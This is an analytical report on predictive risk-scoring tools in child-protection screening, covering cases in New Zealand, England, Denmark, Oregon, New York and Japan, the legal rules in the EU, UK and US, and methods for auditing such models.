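Officials at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wanted to score babies rather than new referrals. Their study would have rated all 60,000 children born in a year and observed them for two years to see whether the predictions came true, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). The minister, Anne Tolley, refused, saying the children were not "lab rats". The Children's Commissioner doubted that an ethics committee would ever have approved the study. A statistician at the University of Otago had already written a damning scientific review of it, as McLean reported in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*.

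The main objection to the study was that officials would know which babies had high scores and do nothing. Once officials have a list of babies they believe to be in danger, leaving those families alone is a decision. In the study's defence, the babies would have received the same services as if nobody had scored them, and a model is easier to test when it doesn't affect anyone's treatment. Testing on past records avoids the objection, and the developers had already done that.

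The ministry then planned a narrower trial in which staff would use the model when they received a report of suspected abuse, according to Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*. Allegheny uses its tool in a similar way. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, concludes in a case study that the political reaction ended the algorithm's use in New Zealand.

Hackney got as far as piloting its Early Help Profiling System, which searched records of school exclusions, truancy, youth offending, domestic abuse and earlier referrals for families who might need support. The council did not tell people it was using their details this way, according to the Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge*.

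Hackney Council had paid the system's supplier, Xantura, £361,400 since 2015, though some of that may have been for other work. The council also kept secret which facts could trigger an alert, according to the newspaper article *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*. A parent who does not know about the system, or what information it uses, cannot correct a mistake in it. Secrecy can also make an alert less useful to social workers, because they cannot tell whether it contains anything new.

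When the pilot ended, the council said it had "not been able to realise" the benefits it had hoped for, according to ITPro's *Automated software proves faulty for councils*. Staff did not act on the alerts during the trial, so the council could judge whether the alerts looked plausible but not whether they helped any family.

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, population about 70,000, wanted an early-warning system for vulnerable children. According to the Eticas Foundation, the design gave a family 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. People reacted with uproar and mockery, and one parent joked about having forgotten the dentist. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, lists the system among the few automated tools in Danish government that set off widespread political debate.

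Supporters of such systems had a gentler aim than the points suggest. In *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (Ratner and Elmholdt, 2023), a manager at a Danish municipality said that prediction would let staff offer help before a child showed any symptoms, perhaps even before birth. But the earlier a system is meant to identify risk, the more families it has to score that nobody has raised a concern about, whereas a tool that ranks referrals at least starts with a family someone is worried about.

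### Oregon's two explanations

Oregon's hotline workers began using the Safety at Screening Tool in December 2018. It gave each child two scores from 1 to 4, one for the risk of removal if staff investigated and one for the risk of a later investigation if they closed the report. The state stopped using the tool at the end of June 2022, weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in the Allegheny tool that had inspired it.

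Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff by email that it would stop using its risk score and that the change would reduce disparities in which families the state investigated, according to *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022). A spokesman gave a different reason in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse Risk Algorithm* (2022). He said that the score could not be combined with Structured Decision Making, the checklist that the state was adopting, and denied that biased results or press coverage had led to the decision.

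Oregon DHS's *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report* says the state had been working with the checklist's supplier since 2020, which supports the spokesman's account. His technical argument is weaker. He contrasted the checklist's "family specific information" with the tool's aggregate data, but the tool calculated each score from the individual child's history and the current report. The state could also have shown workers the score alongside the checklist.

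Oregon had also tried to correct for race, by setting different cut-offs for different groups. In Oregon DHS's tests of the removal model, these were the shares of children who stayed at home but whom the model would have flagged:

| Group | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black children | 15% | 21% |
| Group coded "NV", apparently Native American children | 34% | 27% |
| All children | 17% | 21% |

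The model had therefore not been flagging Black children unusually often by this measure. The largest imbalance affected the "NV" group, and the correction reduced but did not eliminate it. The correction also lowered overall accuracy from 81 to 79 percent and increased the total number of false alarms, though the model missed fewer removals. Because these figures compare the model's predictions with actual removals, they cannot reveal bias in the removals themselves. They also cannot show whether disparities grew or shrank once staff were using the tool.

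### Did anyone check what happened to the children?

Oregon came closest to planning an evaluation. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* listed the results the agency expected by December 2019, including fewer investigations of low-scoring children, less racial disproportion in placements, and fewer closed reports leading to an investigation or placement within two years. The agency could not have known that last result by the deadline, because the first 11 screeners had started using the tool only a year earlier.

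The brief warned that the tool's effect would be hard to isolate. Oregon was merging its local hotlines into one at the same time, and about 70 percent of the new hotline's staff came from outside child welfare. Introducing the tool in some randomly chosen teams first would have solved much of this problem.

The figures from after the withdrawal are no more informative. In the year to September 2022, staff assigned 46,136 of 87,529 reports (53 percent) for investigation, according to Oregon DHS's *2022 Child Welfare Data Book* (2023). Two years later, they assigned 45,918 of 94,906 (48 percent) (Oregon DHS, 2025). Investigators received almost the same number of cases, while screeners closed about 7,600 more reports. These totals don't show whether the additional reports were safe to close. Oregon DHS still says that its reviews of child deaths and other critical incidents point to a need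 for less bias and more consistency at first contact.

Withdrawing a model can also end an outside inquiry. Sweden's data-protection regulator was inspecting a model that the social insurance agency used on claims for benefits to care for a sick child. Computer Weekly reported that the agency stopped using the model during the inspection, and that the regulator closed the case because the risks had ceased. Ending the model's use protects future claimants, but how it affected earlier ones remains unresolved.

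Kishimoto and Kudo argue that agencies should decide before launch what results would make them stop using a model, and record their reasons if they do stop. They think this matters particularly in Japan, where officials are reluctant to admit that a programme has failed and may let it continue. The same rule would also keep agencies from dropping a useful tool after one bad news story.

### What withdrawal can cost

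Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of New Zealand's model before working on Allegheny's, said it could identify the fifth of newborns who were ten times as likely as the others to be maltreated. AUT's *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* describes the government's narrower plan as a "no" to the protection the model could offer. If the claim is right, the top fifth would contain about 71 percent of the children who were later maltreated (0.2 × 10 / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8)). In the worked example based on American tools, the top fifth contained about 55 percent of later removals. Part of the difference could be real, because risk varies more among newborns in general than among children who have already been reported.

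Crampton (2023), an economist at a New Zealand think tank, complains that one bad ministerial decision sent the work to America and can do lasting harm. The philosopher Tim Dare, who co-wrote an ethical review for Allegheny, called the "lab rats" remark inflammatory rhetoric. Both assume the tool would have helped, which nobody had shown by 2015. The later Colorado trial makes a benefit more plausible for a tool used at screening, but it provides little evidence about scoring newborns.

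Oregon's own tests are better evidence that dropping a model can leave a problem unnoticed. Oregon DHS calculated the scores that 144,166 children in past reports would have received. Staff, who had no scores at the time, had closed the reports of a third of the children with the highest score for removal, and roughly 570 of those children (40 percent) still entered foster care within two years. Staff had also investigated about a third of the children with the lowest score, and about 1 percent of those they investigated were removed.

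Abandoning the score does not correct such decisions and makes them harder to find. Oregon, however, replaced its score with a checklist rather than returning to unaided judgement. Its hotline manager, Kristen Khamnohack, wrote that the checklist would help staff make consistent, accurate and equitable decisions. It may also catch some of the same children as the score. The state could test this by calculating the old scores without showing them to anyone and following the high-scoring children whom the checklist screens out. Families who object to the use of their records would have reason to object to this too.

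How much an agency loses by dropping a model also depends on whether staff were using its score. In Douglas County, where the score rarely changed a decision, removing it would have made little immediate difference.

### Agencies that kept theirs

Allegheny had several of the same problems, including wrong scores and criticism of the racial gap, but it rebuilt its tool and paid for outside evaluations. Allegheny dropped its re-referral model a month before Oregon's first screeners began using a tool that included a similar prediction.

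The large Colorado county let researchers randomise who saw the score, so its managers had evidence about harm when they decided whether to continue. But an agency may keep a tool without proof that it helps, as Douglas County also did after an inconclusive trial. Changes of leadership may matter as much as results. The Illinois programme had been central to the reforms of Walker's predecessor, and Oregon was about to hire its eighth child-welfare director in six years when it dropped its tool.

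Mie Prefecture in Japan kept its tool even after a child's death. In February 2022 a nursery reported bruises on a small girl, and the child guidance centre decided not to take her into custody. The next day the tool displayed 39 percent, the share of similar past cases in which staff had taken the child into custody. Nobody updated the figure, and the girl died in May 2023, aged four. News coverage gave the impression that staff had trusted the AI and left her at home. Kishimoto and Kudo point out that staff had decided before they saw the number.

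The official review found that staff had hardly used the tool's analysis, and recommended better use of it. Staff had mainly used the tool's tablets to share photographs and notes. Mie had reported that, in the best cases, the time from a report to the end of the initial response fell from about 26 hours to 10, probably because of the tablets more than the score. The prefecture now tells staff to check the AI's assessment every time. It is far from clear that this would have saved the girl, since the centre's director said that 39 percent had seemed about right, and staff could just as easily have found such a figure reassuring as alarming.

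## What does the law require of an agency that uses one?

An agency that scores child-protection referrals must mostly follow general laws on personal data, discrimination and fair procedure. The European Union's AI Act adds stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, but these do not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether they cover child-protection screening. UK law gives people extra safeguards when no human has a meaningful part in a decision. The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so families rely on the Constitution and civil-rights statutes, which protect them much better against having a child removed than against being investigated.

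We can compare these rules using a hypothetical tool that shows a screener a score from 1 to 20 beside each new referral. The score is based on the family's past records, and staff make the decision. A stricter version also screens in referrals with scores of 18 or more by default.

### Is the score high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act lists high-risk uses in its Annex III. The closest entry, point 5(a), covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

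Read literally, this wording excludes the imagined tool, because people don't apply for a child-protection investigation and few parents would consider one a benefit. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describes the services covered as ones that people apply for or receive, and that they need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. Its examples include social assistance, housing support and childcare, but not child protection. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, part of the Act's explanatory text, mentions help with maternity, illness, old age and unemployment, but not child protection either.

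The purpose of the rule supports the opposite reading. The European Commission warns that a faulty system could single people out for inspection or put them in a lower-priority group, and a screening score can do both. The Commission's high-risk examples include a tool that ranks people for scarce home-care hours and one that flags benefit claims for investigation, even though a human then handles the case. But these examples all concern access to a benefit or service, so they would fit the imagined tool much better if its score also affected which families got help. In Northampton, high scores led to more services as well as more placements, so an EU agency with similar results would find it hard to argue that its tool had nothing to do with access to services.

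Two other entries in Annex III could matter. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending first responders, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives police calls as an example. A teacher's report about a hungry child would probably not count as an emergency call. The other entry covers tools that police use to predict who will become a victim of crime, so the same model could be high-risk when police use it but not when social workers do.

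If the tool does fall under Annex III, calling the score advisory does not exempt it. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that a system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, as the score does. A language model that only summarised the referral might qualify, since the draft guidelines exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, as long as the case handler must review the reports too.

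None of this is settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that it is not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The literal reading seems slightly stronger for a tool that only helps to decide whether to investigate, but an agency that relied on it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

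Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some forms of social scoring. The ban covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. One example in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices resembles Gladsaxe's abandoned plan. In that example, an authority profiles families to find children at risk and acts even on minor matters such as missed doctors' appointments. The ban is less likely to cover the imagined tool if it uses mainly child-protection records and scores only families whom someone has reported. Adding records from unrelated services would make the ban more likely to apply.

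### What high-risk status would require, and when

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the imagined tool, that authority would have to include the power to close a referral that scores 20. The agency would also have to monitor the tool's performance, keep its logs and tell people that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

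Before first using the tool, a public agency must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must identify who could be harmed and how, describe the human oversight, and explain what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A proper assessment of this tool would cover parents who face a needless investigation and children whose low scores might falsely reassure staff.

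These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out by then.

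If an agency already uses a tool on that date, the duties apply only once the tool's design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that launches its tool in November 2027 could therefore have over two and a half years longer to comply than one that launches a month later. Replacing the model with one that uses different records, as Allegheny did in 2018, would probably count as a significant change. It is less clear whether refitting the same model to newer cases would.

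The July regulation also lets an agency reuse parts of its data-protection impact assessment in its rights assessment. It allows suppliers and agencies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias, but only when no other data will do and strict safeguards are in place. Without data on ethnicity, auditors could not tell whether the score treats racial groups differently.

Agencies that use an AI system of any risk level must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the people on whom they use the system. The amended text does not require an agency to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. Training material that some staff never read, as happened in Douglas County, might therefore be enough to comply.

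Families would also gain a right to an explanation. Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human made the decision, so it fits the imagined tool well.

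The right to an explanation under Article 86 starts on 2 August 2026, according to *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, and the July regulation did not change that date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk now start in December 2027. A family that asked for an explanation in December 2026 could expect the agency to reply that the right does not yet cover any system. According to a legal commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is also unlikely to change much in practice, because it covers only high-risk systems and data-protection law already contains a similar right.

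### When does a score count as an automated decision?

That older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards.

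Article 22 might apply to the imagined tool even though a person decides whether to investigate, because of a December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for details, the company explained only in general terms how it calculated scores. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

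The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the decision properly, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor.

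For the imagined tool, the legal outcome depends mainly on how much the score affects decisions. An investigation probably counts as a significant effect, because it brings a caseworker into the home and can end in a court case. But if staff use the score as the Douglas County teams did, it isn't plausible that they draw strongly on it.

The version with a default screen-in is harder to judge. Allegheny's staff followed the "mandatory screen-in" label 61 percent of the time, well short of "almost all cases". But an agency where supervisors override only 2 percent of high scores would look much more like the banks in the SCHUFA case. A low override rate would not prove that staff relied on the score, because they might have reached the same decisions without it. The best evidence would be a comparison of decisions made with and without the score, like the one in the Colorado trial.

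The ruling also concerned a score produced by a separate company. An agency that runs its own model has all the information it needs to explain a decision, so the gap that worried the Court would be smaller. A score from an outside supplier that keeps its method secret, as Hackney's did, would be much closer to SCHUFA's.

If Article 22 applies, the agency needs a law that authorises the practice, because families do not sign contracts with child-protection services and can hardly consent freely. That law must protect people's rights and interests. The conditions are stricter if the score uses health or other sensitive data. The GDPR's explanatory text also states that decisions covered by Article 22 should not concern a child, which is a problem for a tool that scores children.

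In a 2025 case about the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court explained what families could then ask to know. A person is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that produced the result, and a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. For the imagined tool, the agency might tell a parent that the family scored 18 and would have scored 13 without two referrals from last year.

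The rest of the GDPR applies even if Article 22 does not. The agency needs a legal basis for using the records and must keep them accurate. It would almost certainly have to carry out a data-protection impact assessment, because the tool systematically evaluates people and uses sensitive data about vulnerable people.

### What binds a council in the United Kingdom?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. The government can make regulations that define meaningful involvement more precisely.

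A screener who reads the allegation, weighs it against the score and can close the case would probably meet this test, but a supervisor who approves every high score within seconds might not. The SCHUFA ruling came after the UK left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

The 2025 Act generally permits automated decisions if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. But it keeps much tighter limits on decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Because social-work files contain a lot of health information, the Act relaxes the rules less for child protection than for services such as parking permits.

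Child protection law also limits how a council in England can use the score. Under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, a council must make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. A low score of 3 would not excuse a council that ignored a credible report of a beating. If the new allegation were trivial, a high score of 19 based only on old records would be a weak reason to suspect harm.

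Councils must also meet the public sector equality duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not need to find that the software was biased. A council that bought the imagined tool without checking how it treats different groups could lose a legal challenge on the same ground.

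Transparency requirements are weaker. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and many of the public bodies attached to them, to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool. The government encourages councils, which run children's social care in England, to do the same but does not require it.

The record for the Disclosure and Barring Service's AI summaries shows what the public misses when a council publishes nothing. Illingworth reports that it names the three models behind the tool and describes tests on made-up data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. It also lists the risk that caseworkers will rely too heavily on the summaries. Outsiders could not have criticised the proposed remedies without the record. Illingworth objects that these remedies, such as training, guidance and management oversight, amount to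 telling people to rely on the tool less.

The UK government supports councils in using AI and other digital technology in children's social care. *Predictive AI in children's social care*, by the family-law barrister Baljinder Bath, argues for a pause before going ahead with predictive tools. The published evidence from England supports some caution, since none of the 24 models in the 2020 study met the researchers' threshold. Government support does not change a council's legal duties, so a council that adopted the imagined tool would still have to justify it under the rules above.

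### Due process in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long treated parents' care of their children as a protected liberty. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what procedure is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

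The test helps parents most when the state tries to remove a child. Their interest is strongest then, and they are entitled to a hearing, usually before the removal unless there is an emergency. But in *Watterson v. Page* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the right to family integrity does not include a right to be free from child-abuse investigations. A parent who complained only that a score of 19 had led to an investigation would therefore probably lose.

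An agency could not use the score alone to force a parent to let it into the home. In 2021 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that a child-protection agency needs probable cause before a court can order a parent to allow a home inspection. The agency has to connect the specific allegation to what it expects to find in the home. A high score based on past referrals and jail records would do little to establish that connection.

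People have successfully challenged automated assessments when they had a benefit to lose. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the state's method of setting care budgets for people with developmental disabilities violated due process, partly because it relied on flawed data and produced unreliable results. Those people were already entitled to care. A family being screened has no similar right to a particular decision, so the case helps mainly when a score leads an agency to cut off services.

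The Constitution gives a child even less protection when staff wrongly close the child's referral. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a county received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son but left the boy at home, and the father later beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated due process, because the state generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private violence. The same rule would apply if a low score contributed to the mistake.

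In *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found that a council's failure to protect four children from severe neglect and abuse had violated their right not to suffer inhuman or degrading treatment. A missed case can therefore lead to a human-rights claim in Britain that would usually fail in the United States.

### Disability and race in US law

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbid child-welfare agencies from discriminating against disabled parents. An agency can act on evidence that a parent's behaviour endangers a child, but it cannot treat a diagnosis as proof of danger. A 2024 rule from the federal health department applied this prohibition specifically to child welfare and barred decisions based on stereotypes or generalisations about disabled parents.

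If the imagined model adds points for mental-health treatment, the agency could defend this by saying that it assesses each family individually before it decides anything. That defense would be stronger for the advisory version than for the default screen-in, where the points could trigger an investigation on their own. No court appears to have decided the question, and no outcome has emerged from the complaint about the AFST that a Pittsburgh lawyer sent to the Justice Department in 2022.

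Race claims are harder to win. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private citizens can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, so a family could not win in federal court just by showing a gap like the one the ACLU's auditors found between Black and other households in Allegheny.

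Federal agencies used to be able to act on unequal effects without proof of intent, but the government has been scaling back this enforcement. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed unequal effects as a basis for liability from its own Title VI rules.

An agency that tries to correct a racial gap can also run into legal trouble. Oregon's separate cut-offs meant that two children with the same predicted risk could get different scores because of their race. US courts rarely allow a government to classify people by race, even for a benign purpose.

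### Federal policy and state law

Federal child-welfare policy encourages agencies to use predictive models but does not regulate how they use them on families. An executive order of November 2025 told the health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics, mainly to recruit foster carers and match them with children. The March 2026 brief from the Administration for Children and Families promoted risk models for child protection more directly. FREOPP, a think tank that favours these tools, reports that Idaho uses a statewide model. It also says the brief stresses that models should support professional judgement and recognises concerns about bias and transparency. But the brief is guidance, so a family cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.

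The Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act, the main federal statute on child-abuse reports, requires states that accept its grants to have procedures for screening reports and assessing risk promptly, for telling people the allegations at first contact, and for letting them appeal official findings of abuse or neglect. None of these conditions requires a state to disclose or explain a risk score.

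The Act also lets agencies keep unproven reports in their files to help assess risk later. FREOPP wants states to keep screened-out referrals and earlier investigations for this purpose. More history might make the model more accurate, but old, unconfirmed accusations would also affect a family's score for longer. Pennsylvania requires agencies to erase some of these records, and the GDPR forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

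A few states regulate their own agencies' use of AI. Since February 2024, Connecticut has required state agencies to assess a new AI system for unlawful discrimination and disparate impact before they use it. Connecticut runs child protection at the state level, so the law would cover the imagined tool there. In Texas, a law in force since January 2026 forbids government bodies to use certain kinds of social scoring, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later postponed it. The original text applied to those "doing business" in the state, which may not cover a county child-protection office.

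### What could a family enforce?

The table shows what a family could do about the imagined tool in December 2026.

| A family wants to | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the data behind the score | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Depends on state law |
| Contest a decision that no human meaningfully made | Yes | Yes | Only if it affects a protected right |
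| Get an explanation of the score's role in a human decision | Doubtful before December 2027 | No specific right | No general federal right |
| Challenge discrimination | Yes, largely under national law | Yes | Yes for disability; for race, only with proof of intent |
| Hold the agency liable for a missed case | Possible under human-rights law | Possible under human-rights law | Rarely under the Constitution |

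In the EU and the UK, a family's most useful first step is to request its personal data, which should include the score. The agency can withhold some of it, for example to protect the person who made the report. If the agency refuses without good reason, the family can complain to the data-protection regulator or go to court. The family can also claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of data-protection law. The AI Act adds a right to complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. In Britain, a family can also ask a court to review whether a council acted lawfully, but must normally do so within three months.

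An American family has a realistic legal claim if caseworkers unlawfully entered its home or removed a child, or if the agency discriminated against a disabled parent. A claim over entry or removal would be about what the caseworkers did, and the score would be at most part of the evidence.

Families cannot directly enforce some duties. Agencies submit the AI Act's rights assessment to a regulator, and Britain's transparency standard is government policy that does not bind councils. Many families will not know they have anything to enforce, because agencies often do not tell people about referrals they screen out. If staff missed a child's case, another adult would usually need to find out about the referral and bring the claim for the child.

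## How should such a model be audited?

An audit should examine the score's legal purpose, the records it uses, how it is calculated, and what happened to the children. The hardest part is finding missed cases among the referrals that staff closed, because nobody investigated those families. The law requires some agencies to assess their tools but mostly lets them choose the method. Allegheny County has done much of this auditing through separate studies, while outside auditors in New York City have looked mainly at how agencies govern their tools.

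An auditor should follow the steps below in order, because an early failure can make later results meaningless. The stopping points are suggestions, and an agency should set its own before it sees any results.

| Step | Data needed | Who could check independently | Result that should stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | Written purpose, data agreements, log of who opened scores | Regulator or outside lawyers | No legal basis, or use for another purpose |
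| Data quality | Random sample of case files beside the model's inputs | Government audit office | Errors that often move families across a cut-off |
| Accuracy on later cases | Scores and outcomes from after the training period | Statisticians who did not build the model | No better than a simple rule or the existing checklist |
| Errors by group | The same, with race, disability and income | University or civil-rights body | A group with clearly more missed cases or false alarms that the agency cannot justify or correct |
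| Displayed score against intended one | Log of every score shown, with the inputs and model version | Software auditor | Any unexplained mismatch, until someone fixes it |
| Effect on decisions | Decisions made with and without the score | Separately hired evaluators | Staff follow scores they have reason to think wrong, or ignore the tool |
| Effect on outcomes | Hospital and death records for both groups | Researchers who control the random assignment | More harm with the score, or no sign of benefit by a date set in advance |

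### Purpose, records and accuracy

Allegheny County commissioned a review of another of its models, which selects families with newborns for an offer of voluntary support. In *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families* (2019), technology-policy researcher Michael Veale warned that officials might later use the score for something else. He recommended a public, binding pledge on the score's purpose and a promise never to use it to start investigations. Deleting old scores would do little to protect families, because anyone with the model and the same records could recalculate them. An auditor should therefore compare the stated purpose with what staff do, including who opens the scores and why.

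Data quality needs its own check. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS-OIG) has been auditing how states handle child-abuse reports. HHS-OIG estimated in *West Virginia Did Not Comply With Intake, Screening, Assessment, and Investigation Requirements* that the state broke at least one requirement in handling 91 percent of screened-in reports. Iowa did better, with 35 failures in a sample of 100, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Thirty-Five Percent Is the Good News From Iowa's Child Protection Audit* (2026).

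Those rates are a poor guide to whether a model's inputs are sound. In Iowa, 27 of the 35 failures involved letters to parents that were late or undocumented, which would hardly affect a risk score. Three other reports had no documented interviews with other children in the home, and that kind of gap could leave evidence of abuse out of a model's inputs. The auditor should draw a random sample of files, rebuild the model's inputs by hand and see how often the score changes.

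New York City's child-welfare model is an example of what to look for in an accuracy test. Since 2018, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used the model to choose open investigations for an extra review. It estimates the chance of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse within two years. Each year, a quality-assurance unit reviews the investigations with the highest estimates, about 3,000 of the 50,000. According to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), ACS retrained the model on 815,284 records from 2012 to 2022 and tested it on 205,241 other records from the same years.

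That test cannot show how the model performs on later cases. For a stricter test, an auditor could train the model on investigations up to 2018, whose two-year outcomes the agency knew by the end of 2020, and test it on investigations from 2021 and 2022. ACS states that no family appears in both the training and the test data for two of its other models, but it does not say this about this one. An auditor should therefore check for this overlap, the mistake that inflated the AFST's first accuracy figures.

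High overall accuracy can hide poor performance on the cases a model is meant to find. The questionnaire-based model that Moon and colleagues examined was right 86.4 percent of the time overall, but they found it worse than random guessing at spotting children who would not return home. An auditor should ask for sensitivity and precision at the cut-off that staff use, and compare them with those of a simple rule.

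New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) compared an earlier version of its model with the agency's old criteria in an internal audit, which journalists obtained through a records request. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that the model predicted harm better than those criteria, which included having a child under one or a caretaker who used drugs. ACS also acknowledged that the model's flags were more likely to be wrong than right. That is a good reason not to treat a flagged parent as a probable abuser, but it is no reason to stop using the model, because the outcome it predicts is so rare.

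The same internal audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing Summarizes The Last 30*. ACS attributes this partly to real differences between groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases". An auditor cannot separate the two using ACS's own records, because ACS staff decide which allegations to confirm. The auditor would need to compare missed cases and false alarms across groups using an outside measure, such as injuries recorded by hospitals.

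### Was the right score on the screen?

A model can pass every test on historical data and still show staff the wrong number, as the AFST did in its first year or so. Allegheny County DHS later published a graph of screening decisions against both the displayed and the correct scores. The graph was useful for studying how staff behave, but a routine check could have revealed the fault much sooner.

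The county's models always give the same result for the same inputs, so a second computer can recalculate each day's scores and list any that differ. It needs a copy of the records as they stood when the screener ran the tool, because the county may correct or erase them later. It also needs to rebuild some inputs from the original records, because if a faulty query turns an earlier removal from home into a zero, recalculating from that zero will reproduce the wrong score.

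### Did the score change anything?

ACS has not studied how the extra review affects a case, including whether the child enters foster care. A spokesperson told The Markup that an experiment to measure this was not feasible. But one seems feasible from the published figures, because the agency can review only about 6 percent of investigations and has to leave out the rest.

ACS could review the 2,000 investigations with the highest scores and choose the other 1,000 for review at random from the next 2,000. The unit's workload would stay the same. Researchers could then compare later injuries in the 1,000 randomly chosen cases with those in the 1,000 left out. This would show whether reviews help near the cut-off, but not whether they help families with the highest scores. The Quality Assurance staff do not see the scores, which would make the result easier to interpret.

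If the reviews made no difference, better predictions would not help anyone. ACS might then do more good by changing what reviewers can offer a family, or by giving their time to investigators.

### How to find the missed cases

For a screening tool, the auditor should take a random sample of screened-out referrals, whatever their scores, and give each one a full review. Experienced reviewers would reread the record of the call and the family's history, and speak to the caller and other professionals where the law allows. The reviewers should not know the score or the original decision. Mixing in some screened-in referrals would stop them from assuming that staff had closed every case.

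Suppose an agency closes 10,000 referrals in a year, and reviewers find no missed case in a sample of 300. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this result satisfies:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent, so the agency could have missed as many as 100 cases in the 10,000 even though the sample was clean. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this rate. A clean sample of 600 would lower the limit to about 50 missed cases, and one of 3,000 to about 10.

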